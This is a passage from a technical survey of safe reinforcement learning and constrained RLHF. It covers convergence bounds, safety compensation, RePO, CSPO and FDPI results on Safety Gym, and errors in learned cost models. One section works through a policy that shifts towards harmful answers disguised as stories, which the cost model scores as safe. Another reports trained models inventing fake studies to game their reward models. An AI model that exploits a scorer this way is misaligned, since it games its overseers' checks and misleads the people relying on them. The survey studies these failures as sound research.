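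The corollary's bound is uninformative for a network. To make it informative, the average parameter error would have to be below roughly $10^{-940}$, while the smallest ordinary double-precision number is about $10^{-308}$. Li and colleagues suggest redefining the set of responses when a system masks some tokens, but the bound would still be uninformative, because $1/p_{\min}^2$ is at least $10^{60}$ even with only two permitted tokens at each of 100 positions. The bound is this large because the proof allows for the worst possible ratio between two policies' probabilities for any response, including responses that neither would ever produce. A useful version would have to average over the responses that the policies give.

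### The 7-billion-parameter experiment

Li and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team released. They used about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. They updated the policy with ordinary PPO and used optimism only for the multiplier. They replaced the multiplier's gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ and applied the step to $\log\lambda$ so that the multiplier stayed positive.

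This algorithm is much simpler than the one in the theorem, but there is some reason to expect it to work. Near the solution of the one-state problem, with no KL penalty and both step sizes at 0.6, plain alternating updates circle the solution forever. Making only the multiplier's update optimistic halves the distance to the solution about every 18 updates.

Li and colleagues set the policy's learning rate to $5\times10^{-5}$ and the multiplier's step size to 0.5, choosing large values to make the standard primal-dual method unstable. By the end of training with these settings, the optimistic version met the safety constraint at a competitive reward, while the standard version's safety had deteriorated. On the test prompts, the optimistic version had better average scores for both helpfulness and safety.

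The experiment therefore supports the claim that the optimistic method tolerates step sizes that the standard method does not. It does not show that the optimistic method would beat a standard one with well-chosen step sizes. The same learned models provided both the training signal and the test scores.

### Convergence from human judgements alone

Learned scores add their own errors, which a later section covers. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) avoids these errors by asking people directly during training. It treats a conversation as a discounted CMDP with no fixed end and adapts the natural policy gradient primal-dual method to it.

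That method needs the advantage of each action. To estimate it, the algorithm generates two runs from a state $s$, the second with $a$ as its first action, and $M$ people vote on which run was more helpful and which was more harmless. A known link function relates the difference in score to the share of votes. With a logistic link, a vote of 73% corresponds to a difference of about 1. To update the multiplier, the algorithm uses votes on whether single runs are harmless. An even split means that the run is exactly at the limit.

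Under the Slater condition, the average reward gap and the average violation over $T$ updates are both at most of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

where $H$ is the length of the runs and $L$ limits how fast the inverse of the link function can change. The first term is the familiar average-iterate rate, and the last comes from cutting runs short. The middle term arises because inverting a noisy vote share gives a biased estimate. Judging more runs does not remove this bias, so each comparison needs more voters.

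The constant $L$ can be very large because near-unanimous votes give little information about the size of a difference, and with $\gamma=0.9$ differences can reach 10. For a logistic link, $L$ is then about 22,000, and bringing the middle term below 0.1 would require more than a trillion votes per comparison. In the simulated test, which had 10 states and 4 actions, 64 voters per comparison did about as well as 256, so the bound is very loose there.

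The larger obstacle for language models is that the algorithm needs comparisons for every state and action in every round, and a state is a prompt plus all the text so far. A second algorithm avoids this by shifting all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and asking people to compare runs from the old and shifted policies. Its rate is slower, $1/T^{1/4}$, and its constants grow with the number of states and actions. In the test it converged much more slowly and depended more on the number of voters. People also have to interact with the shifted policies, which may be unsafe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* addresses this risk with the logarithmic barrier described earlier.

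### Safety compensation

All of these methods limit the average cost, and with a learned cost model, low-cost responses to some prompts can offset unsafe responses to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, later published at NeurIPS 2025. Suppose a model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of 5. The second response is unsafe, but the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero.

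In the running example, a harmless action has a cost of 0, so it can lower the average cost but cannot cancel out a harmful action. In Safe RLHF, the learned cost scores can fall below 0, so a model can offset harmful answers by making its safe answers score even lower. Dai and colleagues first aimed for a non-positive cost on every response. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response, and they added an adjustable margin to compensate.

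Peng and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a model whose average cost was below the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the constraint on average cost did not make the model safer, because it already satisfied that constraint.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with $\max(C(x,y),0)$. Safe responses then count as zero, and in the example above the average becomes 2.5 instead of −2.5. The algorithm divides each batch in two. For safe responses, it only increases reward. For unsafe ones, it optimises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the two parts on the same scale. The weight follows

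$$\lambda_{t+1}=\min\Big(\lambda_t+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),0)\big],\ \lambda_{\max}\Big),$$

so it never falls.

Peng and colleagues prove that maximising over all $\lambda$ in this penalised problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. Their proof does not show that the algorithm converges, and the earlier convergence theorems do not apply because the Slater condition fails. The constraint requires the average rectified cost to be zero, and this cost can never be negative, so no policy can meet the constraint with a margin. A softmax policy cannot meet it exactly either, because it gives every unsafe response some probability. In exact training, $\lambda$ would therefore keep rising until it reached its cap, after which RePO would use a fixed penalty.

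The experiments started from Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference data for one objective and then the other. They evaluated safety on one set of test prompts with the same cost model used in training, and on a largely different set with GPT-4.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
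|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Safe RLHF result for Llama, the average cost is far below zero, yet almost a quarter of the responses are unsafe, which is a clear case of compensation. RePO had the highest share of safe responses in every comparison without lowering the helpfulness score. It still left 4% and 9% of responses unsafe according to its own cost model, and more than a quarter according to GPT-4.

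Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but some of RePO's improvement may come from a greater emphasis on safety in general. RePO's average costs are also lower, especially for Llama, and its penalty can only increase. A stricter limit on the average cost might achieve the same emphasis.

A less drastic change, which would preserve the theory, is to assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe response and 0 to each safe one. A limit of 0.01 then means that at most 1% of responses may be unsafe, on average over prompts. Very safe responses count the same as other safe ones, the constraint is still linear in the response probabilities, and the Slater condition holds whenever some policy is unsafe less than 1% of the time. The unsafe responses could still be concentrated on a few prompts.

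## Simulated robots: violations when costs are estimated

Most of the convergence theorems assume exact costs, gradients and action values. In practice, an algorithm estimates all three from a limited number of runs, usually with neural networks. Researchers mostly study the consequences on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced at OpenAI in 2019, and on its extension, Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023.

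### The tasks and the measurements

In the navigation tasks, a small robot called Point or Car senses its surroundings with simulated lidar and has to reach goals, press buttons, push an object or run in circles. It incurs a cost when it touches or displaces a hazard or leaves a safe region. In the velocity tasks, robots such as the ant and the humanoid have to run as fast as they can without exceeding a speed limit.

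The usual cost limit is 25 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, this limit allows 2.5% of the robot's steps to be unsafe. The papers report the undiscounted total cost, whereas the theorems usually bound the discounted total.

An average cost gives little information about how violations are distributed, so some papers add other measures. Wagner and colleagues report the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no violation. *CSPO* counts the 20,000-step training epochs whose average cost exceeds the limit, and measures how many epochs the policy takes to return below it.

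### Results with a limit of 25

The figures below come from *CSPO*, which introduces a method of the same name. PPO-Lagrangian is a primal-dual method that uses PPO for its policy updates. Each cell gives reward and then cost near the end of 10 million training steps. Both are averages of the middle half of the values from five runs.

| Task | CPO | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
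| Point, reaching goals | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.8 / 27.1 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Ant | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,729 / 18.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 / 18.3 | 4,706 / 14.7 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,113 / 22.5 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,692 / 7.1 |

CPO still violates the cost limit, but by far less than the hundreds its worst-case bound would allow. Its average cost was between 25.0 and 33.3 on the four navigation tasks tested. PCPO met the limit on the three velocity tasks in the table but lost considerable reward.

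Every recent paper discussed here proposes a rival to these algorithms and reports favourable results for it. *CSPO* uses different settings of its main parameter for navigation and velocity tasks. The papers also disagree about the older methods. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) reports that PCPO earned more reward on the ant than the paper's own method but had difficulty finding a safe policy. In *CSPO*, which used the same software library and limit, PCPO was safe on the ant but earned little reward.

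*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average and the standard deviation of costs during evaluation. When the Point robot ran in circles, CPO's average cost was 15, well within the limit, but the standard deviation was 59. A policy with no violations in 94% of episodes and about 249 unsafe steps in each of the others would produce the same two numbers and still satisfy the constraint.

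### Noise near the limit

This variation also makes the average hard to estimate. For CPO on the Point goal task, Sun and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 26 in episode cost. An epoch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes, so the standard error of the estimated average is about 6. An algorithm that relies on one epoch's data can easily estimate a cost of 25 when the true cost is 30. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 680 episodes per update, 34 times as many.

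CPO's average costs exceeded the limit by more than the reported uncertainty on three of the four navigation tasks. Independent errors cannot fully explain this, because they would scatter the costs on both sides of the limit. Selection may contribute. CPO accepts an update if its predicted cost is low enough, so it tends to accept updates whose cost it has underestimated.

Hazra and colleagues try to keep the policy away from the limit. Many penalty methods do nothing until the policy violates the constraint, and then the gradient changes abruptly. Their penalty extends smoothly below the limit, where it gives a small bonus for a lower cost. The bonus levels off so that the policy does not become too cautious. With the small bonus they chose for the Safety Gym tasks, the policy earned high rewards but still violated the constraint frequently.

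### Multipliers that react late

In a primal-dual method, the multiplier responds to past violations and takes time to build up. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a primal-dual method with CPO on a simulated obstacle-avoidance problem, using the same estimators for both. The primal-dual method violated the constraint significantly during training, whether its multiplier started at 0 or at 4, while CPO stayed safe. CPO also recovered much faster from an unsafe start. Because the estimators were the same, the slow multiplier is a likelier cause of the difference than estimation error.

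The CSPO method (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) keeps the slow multiplier but adds a correction that acts immediately. Let $v$ be the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit and $b$ the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters. The smallest parameter change that removes the predicted violation is

$$x=-\frac{v}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the violation, because the estimates are noisy. It does so by adding a quadratic penalty to the objective. At the start of each round of policy updates, this has the same effect as replacing the multiplier $\lambda$ with

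$$\lambda+\frac{\alpha\max(0,v)}{\|b\|^2}.$$

In the one-state problem with limit 0.3, suppose $p=0.9$, the multiplier is zero and the parameter is the log-odds of the risky action. Then $v=0.6$ and $b=0.09$. With the experiments' multiplier step size of 0.035, an ordinary multiplier rises by 0.021 per update and would take 48 updates at that rate to pass 1. With $\alpha=0.3$, CSPO's effective multiplier is immediately about 22. At $p=0.5$, where the cost responds more strongly to the parameter, the effective multiplier is only 0.96.

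Dividing by $\|b\|^2$ makes the correction's effect on the violation roughly the same on flat and steep parts of the cost surface. Near $p=0.3$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ removes an extra fraction $\eta\alpha$ of the excess log-odds, which damps the oscillation. The correction is zero whenever the policy is safe, so the damping works only on the unsafe side and the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum are unchanged. The correction therefore adds no bias.

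The convergence result assumes smooth functions and shows that an idealised CSPO approaches a point that approximately satisfies those conditions, at a rate of order $1/\varepsilon^6$. That point may not be the best safe policy.

On the Point goal task, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to return below the limit, against 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the hopper, the averages were 2.3 and 20.7 epochs. Of six methods, CSPO recovered fastest on six of nine tasks and APPO on the other three. APPO also combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty but does not scale it by the gradient. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. When Point had to press buttons, CSPO exceeded the limit in 104 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 83.

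The correction depends on a good estimate of $b$, which is hard to get when costs are sparse or change abruptly. Noise tends to increase the norm of the estimated gradient, so where the true gradient is small, CSPO may divide by too large a $\|b\|^2$ and correct too little. The implementation limits and smooths the weight $1/\|b\|^2$, which prevents extreme values but cannot recover gradient information missing from the samples.

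### Policies the network cannot produce

Sun and colleagues derive a closed-form solution for their policy update but note that the network may be unable to represent it. If so, the algorithm cannot sample from the solution or evaluate it. They therefore train the network directly with a version of PPO, which does not measure how far the network's policy is from the solution.

Wagner and colleagues use fairly restrictive networks in these experiments. Each has two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions. The variance is the same in every state, so the policy cannot act precisely beside a hazard while exploring freely in open space. It also cannot choose at random between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, because actions sampled from a Gaussian centred between the two would often steer the robot straight at the obstacle.

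A related mismatch arises when researchers switch off a policy's randomness for evaluation, as Sun and colleagues did. This produces a different, deterministic policy, which may violate a constraint that the random one satisfies. When Point ran in circles, their method earned a reward of about 47 during training and 96 in evaluation. The deterministic policy happened to be safe on average in this task, with a cost of 14.

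### No safe update within the KL limit

CPO and FOCOPS both search for a safe policy within a KL limit of the current one, but sometimes none exists. CPO then takes a recovery step, but Sun and colleagues point out that FOCOPS has no comparable remedy. In their evaluation, FOCOPS had average costs of 84 and 92 on the two circle tasks.

FCPO replaces the hard constraint with a penalty, so every update has a solution. According to the FCPO paper, with a large enough penalty and exact updates, the violation never increases, whatever the starting policy. The trained network still exceeded the limit on both goal tasks, with average costs of about 30 and 31.

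A cost limit of zero makes this problem much harder. Wagner and colleagues argue that zero is the right limit when any violation would be catastrophic. They tested twelve algorithms with this limit on eight tasks, with the navigation tasks at their hardest level and 20 million training steps. Their method, SB-TRPO, mixed a step that increases reward with one that reduces cost, keeping at least 75% of the largest predicted cost reduction.

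Each cell below gives the reward, the cost and the share of episodes without a violation.

| Method | Point, reaching goals | Point, pressing buttons | Car, running in circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | −3.2 / 5.8 / 76% | 0.96 / 0.98 / 99% |
| PCPO | −1.6 / 18 / 81% | −2.2 / 8.8 / 76% | 12 / 4.4 / 89% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 / 42 / 47% | 3.2 / 76 / 18% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 / 17 / 79% | −0.72 / 15 / 62% | 13 / 18 / 81% |
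| SB-TRPO | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | 1.9 / 15 / 47% | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% |

CPO's low costs on the first two tasks are unimpressive because its rewards were negative, which means that the robot made little progress or moved away from its target. Wagner and colleagues explain that the recovery steps lead to cautious, useless policies. Improving the reward from there usually requires a temporary rise in cost, which CPO's constraint forbids.

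When the cost limit is zero, the multipliers can only rise, as in RePO, and the result depends heavily on their initial values.

SB-TRPO offers a better compromise on these tasks, but more than half of its button-pressing episodes contained a violation, so it is not safe in the sense that Wagner and colleagues demand. Their guarantee for the practical update is only local. With exact gradients, a small enough step lowers the cost unless the cost gradient is zero, but the guarantee does not establish how low the cost should be after 20 million steps.

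SB-TRPO also omits value networks, which most such algorithms use to reduce noise, and estimates advantages from complete runs. When Wagner and colleagues added the networks on the button task, the reward rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and the cost from 15 to 36. They suggest that the reward network learns well from frequent feedback while the cost network learns little from rare violations, so the policy becomes riskier. However, removing the networks from CPO had no clear effect.

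### The safety paradox

*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the rarity of violations. As a policy becomes safer, its runs contain fewer violations to learn from, so the estimate of which states are safe gets worse, and so does the policy trained on it. Sparse rewards do not cause this decline, because a policy that earns more reward also produces more examples of success.

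Their analysis requires safety at every step. They measure the risk of a state as Hao and colleagues do in their simplest case, by $F(s)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. Suppose $K$ independent runs from a state give the estimate $\hat F$, and $N$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their first theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F-F}{F}\right|\ \le\ \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

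A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so $\mu$ rises. The second theorem shows that, under further assumptions, $\sigma$ does not fall either. The error bound therefore grows as the policy becomes safer.

Yang, Teh and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk. At each step, the agent moves one place towards a hazard with probability $u$ and one place away otherwise. If it starts $L$ places from the hazard,

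$$\mu=\frac{L}{2u-1},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{4u(1-u)}{(2u-1)^3}\,L.$$

(Their variance formula has $L^2$ where it should have $L$, because the variances of independent stages add.) For $L=10$, $\gamma=0.97$ and 100 runs, the bound and the actual standard error compare as follows.

| | $u=0.9$ | $u=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that are violations | 8% | 2% |
| Mean steps to a violation | 12.5 | 50 |
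| Standard deviation of those steps | 2.7 | 35 |
| Standard error of $\hat F$, relative to $F$ | 0.8% | 6% |
| Bound on the expected relative error | 1.8% | 521% |

The relative error grows about eightfold for the safer policy, but the bound grows about 300-fold. Most of the bound's growth comes from its last term, which does not shrink with more runs, even though the real error shrinks.

The theorems also cover only states from which a violation is certain to happen eventually, since they require $\mu$ to be finite. The proof of the second theorem changes the policy one state at a time and assumes that the variance in other states stays the same. This is not true in general, because a run from another state can pass through the changed one.

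The underlying statistical problem is still real. If a policy causes harm in one episode in 1,000, a batch of 100 episodes will contain no harm 90% of the time, and the policy will look safe. How much this matters depends on the cost limit. In the one-state problem, lowering $p$ from 0.3 to 0.001 reduces the standard error of a 100-run estimate from 0.046 to 0.003, but raises the error relative to the true cost from 15% to 316%. With a limit of 0.3, the absolute error matters more, so safer policies are easier to check. With a limit of zero, the algorithm has to find and remove the last few violations with almost no data about them.

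### A second policy that seeks violations

As a remedy, Yang, Teh and colleagues propose training a second policy to cause violations. Their algorithm, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), builds on the method in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). That method increases the reward where the policy can stay safe and reduces the risk elsewhere. It is guaranteed to converge geometrically to the best safe policy, but in practice a neural network has to estimate where the policy can stay safe.

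FDPI works as follows.

1. The main policy collects data until more than 95% of the states it visits, on a running average, look safe.
2. The second policy then collects half of the data, so the total amount stays the same. It learns to maximise its own estimate of the risk.
3. Two multipliers limit the KL divergence between the policies, in both directions, so that the second policy violates the constraint in situations relevant to the first.
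4. The algorithm reweights each sample by how likely the other policy would have been to take the same actions up to that point.

The weights in the last step are products over many actions and can quickly become negligible. The KL limit is meant to prevent this, but its value in the experiments was 5, which is very loose. If the divergence were at that limit in every state, a typical weight would shrink by a factor of about 150 with each action. Doubling the limit to 10 raised the average cost twentyfold.

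The algorithm also treats any estimated risk up to 0.1 as safe, because a network's estimates are almost never exactly zero. With the cost discount factor of 0.97, a violation that is certain to happen in 76 steps would count as safe.

Yang, Teh and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero, 2 million training steps and five runs per task. The table gives reward and cost over the last tenth of training for three of the tasks. The last two columns differ only in whether the algorithm uses the second policy.

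| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | One policy | Two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching goals | 1.5 / 0.90 | 3.8 / 5.55 | 26.5 / 0.61 | 25.8 / 0.09 |
| Point, pushing | 0.5 / 0.60 | 1.9 / 5.17 | 19.1 / 0.78 | 22.7 / 0.44 |
| Humanoid | 251 / 0.00 | 1,300 / 0.22 | 5,351 / 0.09 | 5,270 / 0.01 |

The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is of limited value because both learn only from fresh data, whereas FDPI reuses old data, and both had a fifth of the training steps used in *CSPO*. The comparison between one policy and two is much fairer. With one policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly all tasks, and the cost still spiked late in training. With the second policy, the share of violations rose about tenfold on most tasks, the risk estimates became more accurate, and the spikes largely disappeared. On the goal task, the cost fell by far more than it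 varied between runs, but on the pushing task the difference was well within that variation.

Adding more deliberate violations helped only up to a point. Activating the second policy when 90% of states appeared safe, instead of 95%, reduced the average cost slightly further. At 50%, the average cost was several times higher, possibly because the data then differed too much from the main policy's own experience.

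Even with two policies, the robot took about one unsafe step every 11 episodes on the goal task and nearly one every two episodes on the pushing task. Yang, Teh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is suitable only for simulators, because the second policy is designed to cause harm. Training on a physical robot would need a learned model in which such violations do no damage.

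## A wrong cost model: convergence to the wrong set

Every theorem so far concerns the learned cost $\hat C$ that the algorithm measures, rather than the harm $C$ that the designers want to prevent. The proofs show convergence to policies with $\mathbb{E}[\hat C]\le d$, which may be far from the policies with $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$. Collecting more runs reduces estimation noise but does not remove an error in the cost model.

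### One misjudged response

Suppose a language model can respond to a dangerous request in three ways. A careful answer has reward 0 and cost 0. An openly harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 1. A disguised answer, which gives the same instructions inside a story, also has reward 1 and true cost 1, but the cost model scores it as 0. The cost limit is 0.1.

The starting probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Each KL-regularised update uses a step size of 1 and a multiplier of 2. It multiplies the odds of the openly harmful answer relative to the careful answer by $e^{-1}$, and those of the disguised answer relative to the careful answer by $e$.

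| Updates made | Careful | Openly harmful (measured cost) | Disguised | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.035 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.073 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.024 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.006 | 0.473 | 0.480 |
| 6 | 0.129 | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.871 |

From the second update on, the policy stays within the limit on measured cost. The true cost falls at first, because most of the harm was initially undisguised, and then climbs towards 1. Changing the multiplier would not help, because it does not affect the odds of the disguised answer relative to the careful one.

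This pattern, where the true objective improves and then gets worse, is called over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does badly on new data even by the original measure. Here, the policy would still appear safe on fresh samples scored by the same cost model.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a policy can exploit a scoring error only if it can produce the responses that trigger the error. If the disguised answer started with probability zero, its probability would stay at zero. With a starting probability of one in a million, it still overtakes the careful answer, but after 14 updates instead of 5.

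Measuring the real harm may not be enough either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with one safe and one unsafe action. The multiplier is updated from real costs, but the policy is updated using a model that predicts zero cost for both actions. The multiplier grows without bound, yet the policy stays unsafe because the penalty in its update remains zero for both actions.

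Cost models also err by overestimating cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model of Safe RLHF for penalising certain words regardless of context. Training on comparisons also forces the model to give one response a higher cost even when both are harmless. Such errors mainly reduce helpfulness.

### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty to the reference model keeps the policy's responses similar to those the cost model was trained on. Suppose the scoring error $e=C-\hat C$ lies between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, as with the copying errors earlier, the average error can then grow by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/2}$, which is 0.1 at a divergence of 0.02. At a divergence of 2 the bound is 1, the whole range of the error, so it rules out nothing. Much larger divergences are easy to reach. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language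 Models*, give a formula under which picking the highest-scoring of 256 responses can produce a divergence of about 4.5.

Pinsker's inequality is loose when errors are rare. In the example, the largest probability $q$ that the disguised answer can have within a divergence $K$ satisfies

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.01}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.99}=K.$$

For $K=0.02$ this gives 3.6%, and for $K=2$ it gives 58%. A policy that always gives the disguised answer has a divergence of 4.6, the same as the earlier policy that turned a 1% refusal rate into constant refusal. The KL divergence depends only on how much the probabilities change, so a budget that allows a rare refusal to become universal also allows an equally rare harmful answer to become universal.

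If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the optimum follows from a ratio formula that *GARDO* (2025) uses to explain similar failures in image generators. The odds of the disguised answer against the careful one are $(0.01/0.60)\,e^{1/\beta}$ and do not depend on the multiplier. When the measured cost is at its limit of 0.1, the probability of the disguised answer is 4% for $\beta=1$ and 90% for $\beta=0.1$.

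How much divergence is worth allowing depends on how much the training data reveal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ human comparisons, of which a typical prompt can use a fraction governed by $p$, the gain in true reward within a KL budget $K$ is at most

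$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this ceiling, but it still gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence by only about 0.7. The predicted form closely fitted the experimental results, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. The theorem covers reward without a cost limit, but a learned cost model depends on comparisons in the same way.

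### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a tight limit on KL divergence may not limit scoring errors that have no upper bound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the learned reward into true quality plus an error, and study errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

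The proof moves a little probability to very high scores. Suppose a score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$. A new distribution gives scores above a million a total probability of $10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-18}$. This raises the average by about 150, while the divergence is only about

$$10^{-4}\log\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-18}}\approx0.003.$$

If the tail were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same move would have a divergence of about 100.

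The result also applies to language models because adding a token to the text is deterministic and the score depends only on the finished text. If true quality is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward while their true quality approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow.

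Kwa and colleagues state that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This holds for normally distributed errors, but in general it needs thinner tails than their definition of "light-tailed" requires. Suppose quality is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1. As $\beta$ falls towards 1, the average error grows without limit while the average quality rises only to 1. Below $\beta=1$ the penalised objective has no maximum. Independence is the more doubtful condition, as they acknowledge. It fails completely in the three-response example, because the only error is on a harmful answer.

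The first theorem also applies to a learned cost with the sign reversed. If the cost scores have a heavy lower tail, with some responses scoring far below zero, a policy can meet any limit on the average cost by producing those responses very rarely, and its other responses can stay as harmful as before. This is an extreme form of safety compensation. Replacing negative costs with zero prevents this, but does not correct the score of a disguised answer.

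The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama model were roughly normal. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. If a policy produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. The search could have missed higher-scoring texts, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

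### Stronger divergences

Later work replaces the KL divergence with measures that penalise large probability ratios more heavily. The simplest is the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]\ \le\ \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(e)}.$$

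The $\chi^2$ bound needs only a finite variance, so it holds for the tail $t^{-3}$. The shift that had a KL divergence of 0.003 has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about $10^{10}$. In the three-response example, a $\chi^2$ limit of 1 keeps the probability of the disguised answer below 11%.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) respond to Kwa and colleagues using Rényi divergences, a family closely related to $\chi^2$. They prove that a fixed limit on one of these divergences keeps the learned reward finite when reward tails fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. This rules out unbounded scores but does not show that true quality improves.

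*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves an improvement in true reward using a $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy measures. The result assumes that the learned and true rewards have a correlation $r$ under the reference policy, and the penalty weight is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains. Choosing the weight therefore requires some knowledge of how well the learned reward correlates with the true one.

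### Measurements of over-optimisation

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used a constraint to limit over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. A first run without a KL penalty finds the learned reward at which an independent evaluation stops improving. A second run uses a multiplier to hold the reward at that value while keeping the policy close to the reference. Finding that value requires a trustworthy evaluation, which a cost model with the same blind spot would not provide.

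Wang and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in a learned reward is real. They trained small language models with a KL penalty and used the average of two stronger reward models as the measure of true quality. By the end of training, true quality had levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward did not correspond to any gain in true quality. The policies exploited whatever errors their reward model made. With one reward model, they invented details about nonexistent studies, laws or towns in at least 97% of test questions. With another, they stopped answering most factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead.

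The most direct evidence on safety scores is less alarming. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two language models with a commercial safety judge, Jev, as the reward and a weak KL penalty. They used a second classifier to find harmful responses that Jev had passed with high confidence. Such responses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in the main run. Their rate also fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. In most runs, however, they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses.

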